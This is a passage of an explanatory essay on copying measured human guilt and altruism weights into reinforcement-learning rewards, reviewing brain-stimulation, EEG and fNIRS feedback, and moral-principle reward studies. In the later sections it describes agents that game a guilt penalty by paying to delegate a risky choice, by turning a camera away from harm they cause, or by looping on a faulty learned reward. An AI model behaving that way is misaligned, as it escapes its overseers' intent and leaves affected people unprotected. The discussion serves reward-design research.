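| Weight on partner, overall | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Weight on partner, when behind | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Weight on partner, when ahead | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Gamma stimulation raised the weight compared with both alpha stimulation (p = 0.005) and the sham treatment (p = 0.013). People who usually choose selfishly can appear more altruistic just because they make more mistakes, so Hu and colleagues tested a version of the model in which stimulation could also change how consistently people chose. The simpler version, without that effect, explained the data better.

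The change was small. A person with a weight of 0.13 would give up about 15 tokens for the partner to gain 100, and a person with a weight of 0.15 would give up about 18. Gamma stimulation produced one or two more altruistic decisions in every hundred. The evidence from choices alone is weaker than the evidence from the model, because the overall increases were significant only in one-tailed tests (p = 0.032 and 0.028), which look for an effect in one direction. Both would miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-tailed test.

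The effect was clearest when participants were behind, as Hu and colleagues had expected, but the data don't establish that it was larger then than when they were ahead (p = 0.49 for the difference in weights). Whether participants were ahead or behind (average weights of 0.18 and 0.10) made much more difference than stimulation did.

Hu and colleagues didn't record brain activity during stimulation, so they couldn't check that the two regions became more synchronised. They also left out a condition with the two currents out of step, because the electric fields might have overlapped. Without that condition, they couldn't rule out that gamma stimulation of each region separately contributed to the effect. They consider this unlikely because altruism in their earlier study was related to synchronisation and not to the strength of activity in either region.

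Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that a brain process influences how much people care about someone else's payoff more convincingly than a scan could. But it doesn't give the designer a new way to measure that concern, because Hu and colleagues estimated all the weights from choices. A designer could use their estimate of 0.13 without knowing anything about the frontal or parietal cortex.

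### Rewards decoded from an observer's brain

Brain signals can also enter a reward function directly. A person watches an agent while a program called a decoder estimates from the person's brain activity whether the agent is doing well, and the estimate becomes part of the reward. The person gives feedback without pressing a button or comparing clips. This method requires new recordings of people watching agents, so it is closer to preference learning than to importing a published coefficient.

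Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The decoder turned each recording into a probability p that the observer had seen a mistake, and the reward was

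total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

This α sets the strength of the brain feedback and is unrelated to the α for inequity aversion. If p = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the agent loses 0.12 points. If p = 0.5, the decoder's output means a mistake is as likely as not, so the feedback is zero.

The task reward was sparse, meaning that it covered only success and collisions. Kim and colleagues compared this reward alone with five values of α. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations:

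| α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Moderate feedback seems to have helped, and Kim and colleagues report faster learning with recordings from nearly all 12 observers. But the standard deviations are larger than the average success rates, so the ranking of the values of α is uncertain. Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate feedback reduced collisions, but collisions were more frequent on average with α = 0.1 and 0.2 than with no feedback.

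The recordings came from a public dataset in which 12 people watched a robot other than this simulated arm. Kim and colleagues fed the recordings to the decoder in sequence but don't explain how they matched each one to what the arm had just done. Without such a match, the agent could not have learned from the feedback which of its own actions were mistakes.

Kim and colleagues still had to choose a coefficient when they used brain feedback. They found the best α by running a sweep, and when α was too high, the agent succeeded less often than it did without feedback. The formula also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, because p measures only the probability that the observer noticed one. An obvious but harmless slip with p = 0.95 reduces the agent's reward more than a dangerous action with p = 0.6. In the sharing game, the decoder might detect that an observer disapproves of grabbing,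 but p wouldn't measure how many points the agent should give up to avoid it.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. The signal takes several seconds to respond, but it tolerates movement better than EEG. The team recorded 25 people watching or controlling agents in three tasks, including Lunar Lander, and trained decoders to recognise how well the agent was doing.

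The decoders' F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 67% for telling good performance from bad and 46% when they also had to separate mediocre performance from the worst. Decoders trained on some people didn't transfer well to others. Adding a little data from the new person raised the average scores by 17% and 41%, so each new observer would probably need a calibration session.

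Santaniello, Brower and colleagues then used fNIRS recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm (*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, 2026). Unlike the EEG recordings in the study by Kim and colleagues, these came with the robot's action at each moment, so the researchers could match brain signals to behaviour.

Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the agent's estimates of long-term value (Q-values) helped considerably more. This benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that the benefit came from the information in the signal.

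This information was about the robot's performance, not the observer's values. The researchers trained the decoder on labels that measured how well the robot's actions matched those of near-optimal policies, and they acknowledge that an observer might judge the actions differently. Using this method to set a social weight would be circular, because the optimal policy in the sharing game depends on w, so the designer would have to choose w before labelling the training data.

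## What a learning agent does with a human-sized penalty

Even if an experiment measures guilt correctly and a designer converts the result to the right unit, an agent trained with the resulting guilt weight can match people's behaviour for the wrong reason, and the match may then fail as soon as the situation changes. This is probably true of the match Mehta and Shah found, because the people in the scanner played safe just as often when they had no partner to feel guilty about.

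### People without a partner

Gädeke and colleagues found no sign that the scanner group gambled more in the Solo condition, where participants chose only for themselves, than when a partner's money was also at stake (p = 0.82). A high p-value can result from too little data, so the Bayes factor for a difference in risk premium is more informative. Risk premium is the average advantage a lottery needs before a person takes it half the time. The Bayes factor was 0.17, so the data were about six times more likely if the partner made no difference to risk premium than if the partner did.

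The group outside the scanner gambled slightly more often when they chose only for themselves (p = 0.011), but their risk premiums did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.134). Gädeke and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence of a difference in attitudes to risk.

These results allow a rough estimate of the guilt weight from choices instead of happiness ratings. In the scanner group, each extra cent of average advantage raised the log-odds of taking the lottery by 0.093, and choosing without a partner raised them by 0.015. Having a partner therefore discouraged people from taking a lottery about as much as cutting its average advantage by 0.015/0.093 = 0.16 cents. In the threshold rule, guilt with weight w makes a lottery with half-spread s worse by w × s/2. The average half-spread in this task was about 32 cents, so w is roughly 2 × 0.16/32 = 0.01.

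The same calculation for the other group gives a larger weight, but it is still far below the exchange rates worked out earlier from the happiness ratings:

| Group | Effect of a partner, in cents of average payoff | w from choices (95% interval) | w from happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scanner | 0.16 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | 0.75 |
| Outside the scanner | 2.2 | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.78 |

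The intervals cover only the uncertainty about the partner's effect. The calculation treats every lottery as having the average spread and assumes that the published coefficient is the full difference between the two conditions. An analysis of the individual choices would give somewhat different numbers, but they would have to change a great deal to come near 0.75.

People may still have cared about their partners. Gädeke and colleagues point out that participants always had their own money at stake, which probably diluted any effect of the partner. Participants also switched between the two kinds of choice, and earlier research suggests that people treat someone they feel close to much as they treat themselves. Someone who enjoys a partner's wins as much as they regret the losses would also have no reason to gamble less. But whatever participants felt barely changed how often they played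 safe, so their safe rate of 48.4% must come mainly from how they chose for themselves, including mistakes and ordinary caution about their own money.

### Agents without a partner

Without the guilt penalty, Mehta and Shah's agents have no reason for such caution and should take any lottery that is better on average than the safe option. If the partner leaves, there is no shortfall, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of w. The agent then has the same reward as the agents trained with w = 0, which played safe 10.1% of the time. People without a partner played safe about 48% of the time.

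Nobody has reported testing this prediction, since Mehta and Shah give results only for agents with a partner. To test it, the designer would add a fifth input for the partner's presence and train the agent on rounds with and without a partner. Its safe rate should then be about 46% with a partner and 10% without one. The extra input is needed because each agent receives only four numbers: the safe payoff, the lottery's two outcomes and whether it is the agent's turn to decide. A trained agent can't tell from these whether a partner exists. If someone removed the partner without further training, the agent would still play safe about 46% of the time, which could be mistaken for another match with human behaviour.

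The overall safe rate with a partner cannot reveal this difference. Suppose an agent also dislikes its own bad luck:

reward = own payoff − v × own shortfall − w × partner's shortfall

The agent and its partner face the same odds, so the expected penalties are v × s/2 and w × s/2. With a partner, the agent plays safe if the lottery's average advantage is below (v + w) × s/2. Alone, its threshold is only v × s/2. Here are three agents for which v + w is always 1.118, with safe rates taken or interpolated from the published results:

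| | Weight on own shortfall, v | Weight on partner's shortfall, w | Safe rate with a partner | Safe rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt only | 0 | 1.118 | 46% | 10% |
| Some of each | 0.618 | 0.5 | 46% | about 21% |
| Caution only | 1.118 | 0 | 46% | 46% |
| People in the scanner | | | 48% | about 48% |

When a partner is involved, the best policies of all three agents make the same choice in every lottery, so a lottery-by-lottery comparison could not show which agent resembles people. Only changing who is affected can distinguish the agents, and on that test the agent with no guilt comes closest to the people in the scanner.

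A designer could have fitted v to the participants' Solo choices and only then asked how much guilt the Social choices required.

### Feeling bad and choosing differently

In the scanner group, happiness ratings give a guilt weight of about 0.75, while choices give one near zero. Both estimates could be right, because ratings and choices measure different things. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels.

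Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. An agent with his pain copied into its reward function would always avoid the second toaster, unlike the patient.

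People with normal memories also make choices that don't match what they felt. Kahneman and colleagues describe studies in which patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' overall judgments afterwards depended mainly on the average of the worst moment and the last one, and hardly at all on the procedure's length (a correlation of 0.03). In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was only mildly uncomfortable, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

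A reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards, so it evaluates experiences differently from a person who goes by memory. Suppose an examination causes 2, 5 and 8 units of pain in three successive minutes. The total is 15, and the average of the worst and last minutes is 8. If a fourth minute adds 4 units, the total rises to 19, but the average of the worst and last minutes falls to 6. An agent that minimises total pain would choose the shorter examination, while the person would choose the longer one. Similarly, an agent that gambles for 20 rounds adds up every guilt penalty it receives, but a person may remember mostly the worst loss and the latest one.

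*Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016) measured both feelings and choices in 56 people. In one task, participants won or lost between 20p and £12 and rated how they felt, or how they expected to feel. In another, they chose between sure amounts and gambles involving the same sums. A model based on their feelings predicted these choices better than models based on the amounts alone in 99 of 100 repetitions of the analysis.

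A loss affected people's feelings about as much as a gain of the same size. But when a gamble could bring either, people gave more weight to their feelings about the loss, which made them loss averse. This extra weight did not appear when gains and losses came up in separate choices. An agent whose reward copied only these people's feelings would accept a fair coin toss to win £6 or lose £5, which a loss-averse person might well refuse. Charpentier and colleagues could estimate the extra weight only from people's choices.

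People also have to choose before they know how they will feel, and their forecasts are too extreme. According to the average parameters that Charpentier and colleagues report, people expected winning or losing £1 to affect them about 5% more than it did, and winning or losing £10 about 28% more. A guilt weight taken from feelings after the outcome could therefore be too low for predicting high-stakes choices, although estimates from the lottery experiment suggest that it is much too high for them.

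Some good evidence also supports using happiness ratings, because ratings from one task predicted generosity in another. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 47 people to divide money with another participant in private. In a separate task, each person and a partner received lottery outcomes, and the person regularly rated their happiness. People who were happier when their partner won than when their partner lost gave away 30% of their money on average, compared with 10% for the others.

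The balance between guilt and envy in the happiness ratings predicted generosity. Rutledge and colleagues used "guilt" for the drop in happiness when people did better than their partner and "envy" for the drop when they did worse. The difference between the two had a rank correlation with generosity of magnitude 0.48, and people with stronger guilt relative to envy gave more. Guilt alone had a correlation of only 0.18, which was not significant (p = 0.22). A designer who used the guilt coefficient without envy would lose most of the predictive power. The guilt in this study also differed from the guilt in Mehta and Shah's reward, because the supposed partner, not the participant, chose the lotteries that produced the unequal outcomes.

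Gädeke and colleagues suggest using more trials to test whether changes in happiness affect later choices. Whether they do may well vary between tasks. *Time matters* reports two experiments in which current feelings, short-term expectations and long-term expectations all helped to predict choices, but in different situations. Explaining the structure of the task to participants changed how well each of the three predicted their choices.

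An artificial agent has no comparable gap between feeling and choosing, because training pushes its policy towards whatever earns the most reward. When a designer turns a person's feeling into a penalty, that penalty counts at its full numerical weight in training, even though the feeling may have had little influence on the person's next choice.

### The same weight in different learners

The effect of a reward also depends on the agent that learns from it. Take the three-round sharing game in which the partner leaves after the first grab, and suppose the designer only wants the agent to earn as many points as possible. One agent considers only the current round, while the other plans for all three. The table shows the points they earn:

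| Guilt weight w | Plans one round at a time | Plans all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 (grabs at once) | 36 (shares twice, then grabs) |
| 1.5 | 30 (always shares) | 30 (always shares) |

The guilt weight nearly doubles the short-sighted agent's points because it keeps the partner in the game. It lowers the far-sighted agent's score by 6 points because that agent already had a good reason to share in the first two rounds and now also shares in the last.

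Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) developed the general idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separate the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads a given agent, in a given range of environments, to do best by the designer's measure. For an agent with limited abilities, the best reward function can differ from the measure itself, as it does for the short-sighted agent in the table.

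Guilt may partly serve the same purpose for people, who often find it hard to turn down an immediate gain for a later one. If so, the strength of human guilt suits human limitations, and an agent that plans further ahead might need less guilt to behave equally well. The difference wouldn't matter in Mehta and Shah's simulation, where a choice doesn't affect later lotteries, but it would in most tasks where people depend on one another over time.

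The effect of a penalty also depends on the learning algorithm. In their 2023 study of trial-and-error reward design, Booth, Knox and colleagues also found that designers can overfit a reward function to one algorithm, so that it works badly with another. Mehta and Shah used only PPO, with settings they had chosen using the selfish agents, so their results don't show that 1.118 would produce the same safe rate with a different algorithm. With only two actions and immediate outcomes, most algorithms should get close to the threshold rule, but there is less reason to expect similar behaviour across algorithms in longer tasks.

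Some human features can improve a learner for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) gave simulated agents rewards that depended partly on their past expectations and on how they were doing compared with a standard. These agents were less "happy", meaning they received less of this subjective reward, but in many environments they learned faster and earned more objective reward than ordinary agents. They did badly when the comparisons were too strong or there were too many similar options. The best strength for a human-like term therefore depended on what helped the agent learn in its environment, which a happiness survey cannot determine.

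Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) later looked at what happens when a social reward stops. In *Value Internalization*, they trained a PPO agent to reach a green square on a small grid. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points for arriving, and it lost 0.045 for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agent soon stopped going to the square, whereas a child who has learned to help at home doesn't normally stop as soon as the parents go out. Stopping was the right response to the agent's reward, since a two-step trip had earned 0.31 points with the caregiver there and now lost 0.09.

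Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave another agent a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, the agent used these predictions as its reward and kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. They also applied the method to a task in which the caregiver rewarded the agent for moving a boulder out of another player's way.

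An imported guilt penalty similarly works only while the reward function has access to the partner's payoff, which a simulation always provides. If the agent keeps learning where nobody measures its partners' losses, the penalty stays at zero and the agent can unlearn its caution, even though the designer never changed w. Switching off learning after training prevents this, but it also stops the agent from adapting to anything else.

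### Paying to avoid the blame

An agent trained with a penalty learns to reduce it in whichever way loses the least reward. In Mehta and Shah's simulation, the only way to reduce the penalty is to play safe. The agents with w = 1.118 gambled less often than the agents with w = 1, so they received less total guilt penalty (2.863 compared with 3.105).

Now add a third option. For a fee k, the agent can hand the decision to a bystander who always takes the lottery for both players. The bystander is then responsible for the outcome, so the agent pays no guilt penalty. Taking the lottery itself is worth m − w × s/2 to the agent, and handing it over is worth m − k. With w = 1.118 and s = 15, delegation is the better of the two whenever k is below about 8.4. With a safe payoff of 20, a lottery that pays 43 or 13 and a fee of 1, the options compare as follows:

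| Option | Agent's average payoff | Average guilt penalty | Agent's average reward | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 for certain |
| Take the lottery | 28 | 8.4 | 19.6 | 43 or 13 |
| Delegate | 27 | 0 | 27 | 43 or 13 |

Without the third option, the agent plays safe and the partner always gets 20. When the option is added, the agent delegates, and the partner faces the same lottery that the penalty was meant to discourage. The agent gives up a point to avoid the blame, and the partner gains nothing from the delegation.

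Once the agent can delegate the gamble for a small fee, the size of the guilt weight stops mattering above a low threshold. With a fee of 1 and s = 15, any w above 2/15, or about 0.13, makes delegating better than gambling directly. The agent then plays safe only if the lottery's average advantage is less than 1, whether w is 0.2, 1.118 or 50, so measuring the human weight more precisely wouldn't help. Interpolating between Mehta and Shah's results suggests that the agents would play safe about 11% of the time instead of 46%.

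An even simpler gap in the formula is that it applies the penalty only to lotteries. If the designer added an option that gave the agent 30 for certain and left the partner with nothing, the agent would incur no penalty for choosing it and would prefer it to everything in the table. This can't happen in the original game because the safe option always pays both players the same.

People also avoid responsibility. Gädeke and colleagues describe an experiment by Edelson and colleagues (2018), *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions*, in which participants could choose between a safe and a risky option themselves or leave the choice to their group. Most were less willing to decide when the outcome affected everyone. Guilt couldn't explain this, which suggests that people find responsibility for others unpleasant in itself. In the lottery experiment, participants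 were less happy when they had to choose, by 0.14 standard deviations outside the scanner and 0.24 inside it. This comparison included choices they made only for themselves, so the drop is consistent with people finding decisions unpleasant in general.

An agent that delegates to escape a guilt penalty would therefore again resemble people for the wrong reason. One difference should be easy to observe when the agent would otherwise choose the safe option. That option carries no penalty, so the agent gains nothing by delegating, but a person who dislikes being responsible might still delegate.

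### Not looking at the harm

A second way to avoid guilt is not to find out whether a choice harms someone. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), most people gave up an extra dollar when they could see that taking it would cost someone else four. When the other person's payoff was hidden but they could reveal it for free, many chose not to look and took the extra dollar.

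A learning agent could acquire the same habit if its reward depends on what it observes. In a simulation, the program that computes the reward always has access to what the partner received, but outside a simulation somebody has to measure it. Suppose a delivery robot loses reward whenever its camera shows that it has blocked someone's path, and it can choose where to point the camera. The robot can then avoid the penalty by pointing the camera elsewhere, which may reduce its reward less than taking a longer route would.

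Human sympathy has a comparable problem. If another person's pain acts as a penalty, people can reduce the penalty by helping that person or by ceasing to see them as someone who matters. Zaki argues in *Empathy* that people are motivated to avoid empathy when it would involve suffering, cost them money or interfere with competition. In *Social drives 1*, Steve Byrnes treats sympathy as a reward signal and discusses effects that include compassion fatigue and dehumanisation.

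Nobody has reported testing whether agents trained with an imported guilt weight learn to delegate or look away. But agents do exploit other imperfect rewards, and the package-throwing humanoid and itch-scratching robot described earlier needed no intention to cheat to do so.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner saw the same thing with a learned social reward. When they trained the agent's internal copy of the caregiver's reward on only a twelfth of the data, the copy contained errors. After the caregiver left, the agent reached the green square less and less often, while its internal reward kept rising. The agent was repeating a loop of movements that the faulty copy rewarded.

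### Extending the penalty to delegated choices

A designer who wants to prevent delegation has to change the form of the penalty. One way is to keep part of the responsibility with the agent after it hands over a decision. Let φ (phi) be the share that stays, from 0 to 1. Delegating is then worth

m − k − φ × w × s/2

and it beats taking the lottery directly only if k is less than (1 − φ) × w × s/2. In the example, the highest fee worth paying falls from 8.4 points when φ = 0 to 4.2 when φ = 0.5. When φ = 1, even the smallest fee is too much, because the agent pays for the partner's losses either way.

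Setting φ to 1 would be a mistake in some tasks. Suppose the agent can hand the decision to an expert who knows how the lottery will turn out and plays safe whenever the partner would lose. The agent should be free to do this, and it incurs no penalty if the expert is always right, because the partner never loses. But if the expert is good but imperfect, an agent with φ = 1 takes the full penalty for each of the expert's mistakes, while a human might feel hardly any guilt about having asked the right person.

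So a designer who wants human-like delegation needs a second parameter estimated from human data. The experiment by Gädeke and colleagues can't provide it, because none of the participants could delegate a decision.

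## Whether the human value is the right one to copy

Even if researchers had measured w for the right motive, in the right unit and with a narrow interval, and agents responded to it just as people do, the designer would still know only how heavily people weigh a partner's losses. Whether an agent should weigh them as heavily depends on what the agent is for.

### Simulating people, working with them and treating them well

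Some designers want to simulate people, and for them the human value is by definition the right one to copy, faults included. For example, an economist might test the rules of an online market on artificial traders before real traders use it. If people take foolish risks with each other's money, the artificial traders should too, because more considerate traders would make the economist's forecast wrong.

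Other designers want an agent that people can easily predict. People often guess what others will do by imagining what they would do themselves, so a warehouse robot that gives way about as readily as a human colleague should be easy to work beside. A human value is useful here but not essential, since a robot that always gives way is even easier to predict. Copying people too closely could make an agent harder to predict than one with a fixed rule, because it would also copy their errors, such as the inconsistent choices participants made in the lottery experiment.

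Measured values can also help an agent predict people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI assistant could use models of human decision-making to estimate what its user wants. For example, an assistant that modelled guilt could warn a woman investing her and her partner's savings that she may feel worse about her partner's losses if she decides alone. The guilt weight would be part of the assistant's model of the user, so its own reward function wouldn't need a guilt term.

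A third aim is for the agent to treat people as it should. Mehta and Shah don't clearly separate this aim from simulation. They score their agents by how closely the agents' choices match people's, which suits a simulation, but they present the work as a contribution to value alignment and call these scores "alignment metrics". If people treat their partners badly, an agent could get a perfect score by doing the same.

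### The missing premise

For an agent that should act well, the argument for importing a weight looks like this:

1. People give a partner's losses a weight of w.
2. An agent in this role should give a partner's losses the weight that people give them.
3. Therefore, the agent should give them a weight of w.

An experiment can support only the first step. The second is a claim about how the agent ought to behave, and testing more participants wouldn't make it more likely to be true. The same limit applies if the designer learns an altruism weight by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

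There are several ways to defend the second step. Human weights might be roughly right because people have long experience of living together. People might endorse their own weights after thinking about them. The average might also be a fair compromise between people who disagree, although weights differ between countries, so the designer would have to choose whose average to use. Each of these defences needs evidence missing from the guilt data, for which Gädeke and colleagues asked participants how happy they were, not how much a partner's loss ought to matter.

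Gädeke and colleagues note that unusually low sensitivity to guilt is linked to psychopathy, and unusually high sensitivity is linked to depression and anxiety. We call these extremes harmful because of what they do to people's lives, not simply because they are rare. So if most people felt too little guilt, the average would also be too low.

### One liked partner, or millions of strangers

The guilt weight measures concern for a partner whom participants liked and had just got to know in a friendly 15-minute game. In the scanner experiment, this partner was one of two researchers, matched to the participant's sex, and gave encouragement throughout the game. Gädeke and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with friends, strangers and artificial agents as partners. Until someone does, we don't know how much smaller the weight would be for a stranger.

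If people turned out to give strangers half the weight they give friends, a simulation of strangers should use the smaller weight. If the agent is instead meant to act well, its designer has to decide whether it may favour people it gets on with. A companion robot for one elderly man could reasonably put him first, but a program that allocates hospital appointments should not favour patients who have been pleasant to it, just as a receptionist should not. A designer who wants equal treatment would still have to choose between the friend's weight and the stranger's, because applying either one to everybody would be impartial.

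The number of people affected is another difficulty, because the results of an experiment with one partner fit equally well whether shortfalls are added or averaged across partners. With w = 0.75 and a half-spread of 15, an agent deciding for one partner gambles only if the lottery is better by about 5.6 points on average. If the agent decides for 1,000 partners and adds up their shortfalls, this threshold rises to 5,625 points. The agent would refuse practically every gamble, because the formula counts all the partners' losses but none of their gains. If the designer averages the shortfalls instead, the threshold stays at about 5.6, but each partner's loss counts for only a thousandth as much.

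### Caring too little about numbers

People themselves do something like this averaging. In a task reported by Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 25 people imagined that they were government ministers who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects to save people from flooding. These are the average amounts for some of the projects in the United Kingdom, where all the participants lived:

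| Lives saved | Amount per life | Total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

Participants spent only 13% more to save five people than to save one. The £100,000 limit explains some of the pattern for the largest groups but little of it for the smaller ones, where only two or three participants reached it. The money was imaginary, and some participants may have assumed that flood defences cost much the same however many people they protect. That assumption could justify part of the pattern, but it is about costs rather than the value of lives.

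A reward function that copied these amounts would be dangerous. In Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's model, every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds about £13,800 to the total. If an agent's penalty for harming people starts at 13.2 for one person and rises by 13.8 with each tenfold increase, the penalty is 27.0 for harming 10 people and 54.6 for harming 1,000. The agent would then choose a 45% chance of harming 1,000 people over certainly harming 10, because the average penalty is only 24.6, even though this choice harms 450 people on average.

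Brain data would make this worse. When the same participants read headlines about people in danger while in a scanner, their brain responses grew weaker as the number of people at risk in the UK rose. Their responses to possible losses of their own lottery credits grew stronger as the amount increased. If a designer scaled an agent's penalty for a disaster by the responses to the headlines, the penalty would shrink as more people in the UK were put at risk.

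Other experiments show similar insensitivity. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, asked Americans how much they would give towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children. The average was 47.09, presumably in dollars. Among people who had first said how much they would give to one child, it was 89.92. Thinking about a single child made people give more weight to the number of children, which suggests that people don't fully endorse the answer they give when asked only about the 20. The designer also has two human values to choose from for the same donation, one almost twice the other.

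Some researchers claim that people give less as the number in need grows. In *Compassion Fade*, average donations fell from 24.9 for one child to 21.3 for eight. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals for one victim and for many, so it is uncertain whether donations really fall. But even if people give the same amount to help many as to help one, they are far from valuing each life equally.

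This insensitivity belongs in a simulation of charitable donors but not in an agent that distributes emergency aid, even if every study found the same pattern.

### The case for starting from a measured value

Every reward function gives a partner's losses some weight, even if it is zero, so the designer has to choose one. The best defence of importing a published human estimate is that it reflects many people's responses, rather than the guess of one person or a small team, and outsiders can check the data and the calculations. This defence doesn't assume that people are ideal. A designer who departs from the estimate, for example by doubling it, can be expected to give a reason, such as that the agent works with vulnerable patients. The measured value then serves as a reference point, or as a minimum for the agent's concern.

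This needs a much weaker premise than the original argument. The designer only has to accept that departing from human practice requires a reason, and there is a very good reason to depart from it in the case of scope insensitivity.

Mehta and Shah add that without a human reference, designers might choose the wrong agents. Their selfish agents had the highest "social welfare", 22.7 compared with 18.4 for the agents with the human-derived weight. Mehta and Shah write that comparison with human choices reverses this ranking.

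Part of this gap probably comes from how they calculated welfare. They define it as the agents' total return, which seems to include the guilt penalty. The agents with w = 0.5 scored 2.3 less than the selfish ones, although they played safe only five percentage points more often, and their penalties alone came to 2.1. Adding the penalties back changes the ranking:

| Weight w | Published welfare | Guilt penalty | Welfare without the penalty |
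|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.118 | 18.4 | 2.9 | 21.3 |

The first three agents are now close together, and each result comes from a single training run, so their order means little. In theory the selfish agents should still earn the most for both players, because a lottery that is better on average for the decider is equally good on average for the partner.

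This ranking isn't obviously wrong. Take the lottery that gives 43 or 13 points, when the safe payoff is 20. The agent with the human-derived weight chooses the safe payoff, which gives its partner 8 fewer points on average than the lottery would. If the same choice came up 20 times, the selfish agent's partner would finish with more than the safe total over 99% of the time. Most partners would probably want the selfish agent to decide for them. Human choices and total welfare rank the agents differently, but we can't assume that the human ranking is better.

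Using a measured weight as a floor makes sense only if more concern is better, but in this game a heavier guilt penalty can leave the partner worse off. The designer also has a lot of freedom in choosing the floor, because the same experiment gave weights of about 0.01 from choices in the scanner and 0.48 to 1.38 from happiness ratings. A designer who wanted a low floor could cite the weight from the choices.

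### Writing rewards from moral principles

A designer could instead start from a moral principle and write a reward that expresses it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model. The model played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

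The researchers trained the model with four rewards. Each also included a penalty of 6 for any answer that wasn't a permitted move. The opponent in the main test played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move:

| Reward | Definition | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Own points | To defect |
| Deontological (based on a rule) | −3 for defecting if the opponent has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | To follow the rule nearly 100% of the time, and to cooperate generally |
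| Utilitarian (based on total welfare) | Own points plus the opponent's | To cooperate |
| Game and deontological | Own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To cooperate about half the time while avoiding breaking the rule |

Training with a moral reward also partly reversed selfish play that the model had learned earlier.

Tennant and colleagues chose the penalty of 3 themselves, but its exact size matters little here. With the deontological reward alone, any penalty makes breaking the rule worse than following it. With the combined reward, defecting gains 1 point in the current round whatever the opponent does, so any penalty above 1 outweighs that gain. The utilitarian reward doesn't need a measured weight either, because both players' points count equally under the utilitarian principle.

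They then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves. The deontological model almost always kept to its rule. The utilitarian model cooperated practically every time, even in a game where the highest total required defecting, so it seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that training had attached values to the names. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the morality generalises. Stating a principle clearly in the reward function therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns it.

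Moral theories also disagree with one another. In Mehta and Shah's lottery, a utilitarian agent would add both players' payoffs and compare 2m with 2c, so it would gamble whenever the lottery was better on average, just like the selfish agents. An agent that followed the rule "never risk someone else's money without permission" would play safe every time. The human safe rate is somewhere in between, but we can't infer from it which principle is right. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi say that the choice of values is beyond the scope of their work. If designers write the principle down, people can at least see the choice and argue about it.

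*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025) proposes basing rewards on stated principles and learning users' moral preferences on top of them. Rewards based on principles are transparent and cheap, but they are simple and can't adapt to users with different values. Learned reward models can adapt, but it is hard to see what values they contain.

For an agent that gambles on other people's behalf, the designer could require equal weight for every person affected and learn from each user how much risk they want the agent to take, which principles leave open. The equal-weight rule would prevent favouritism and scope insensitivity. The proposal comes from a position paper, which doesn't show how well this combination works in practice.

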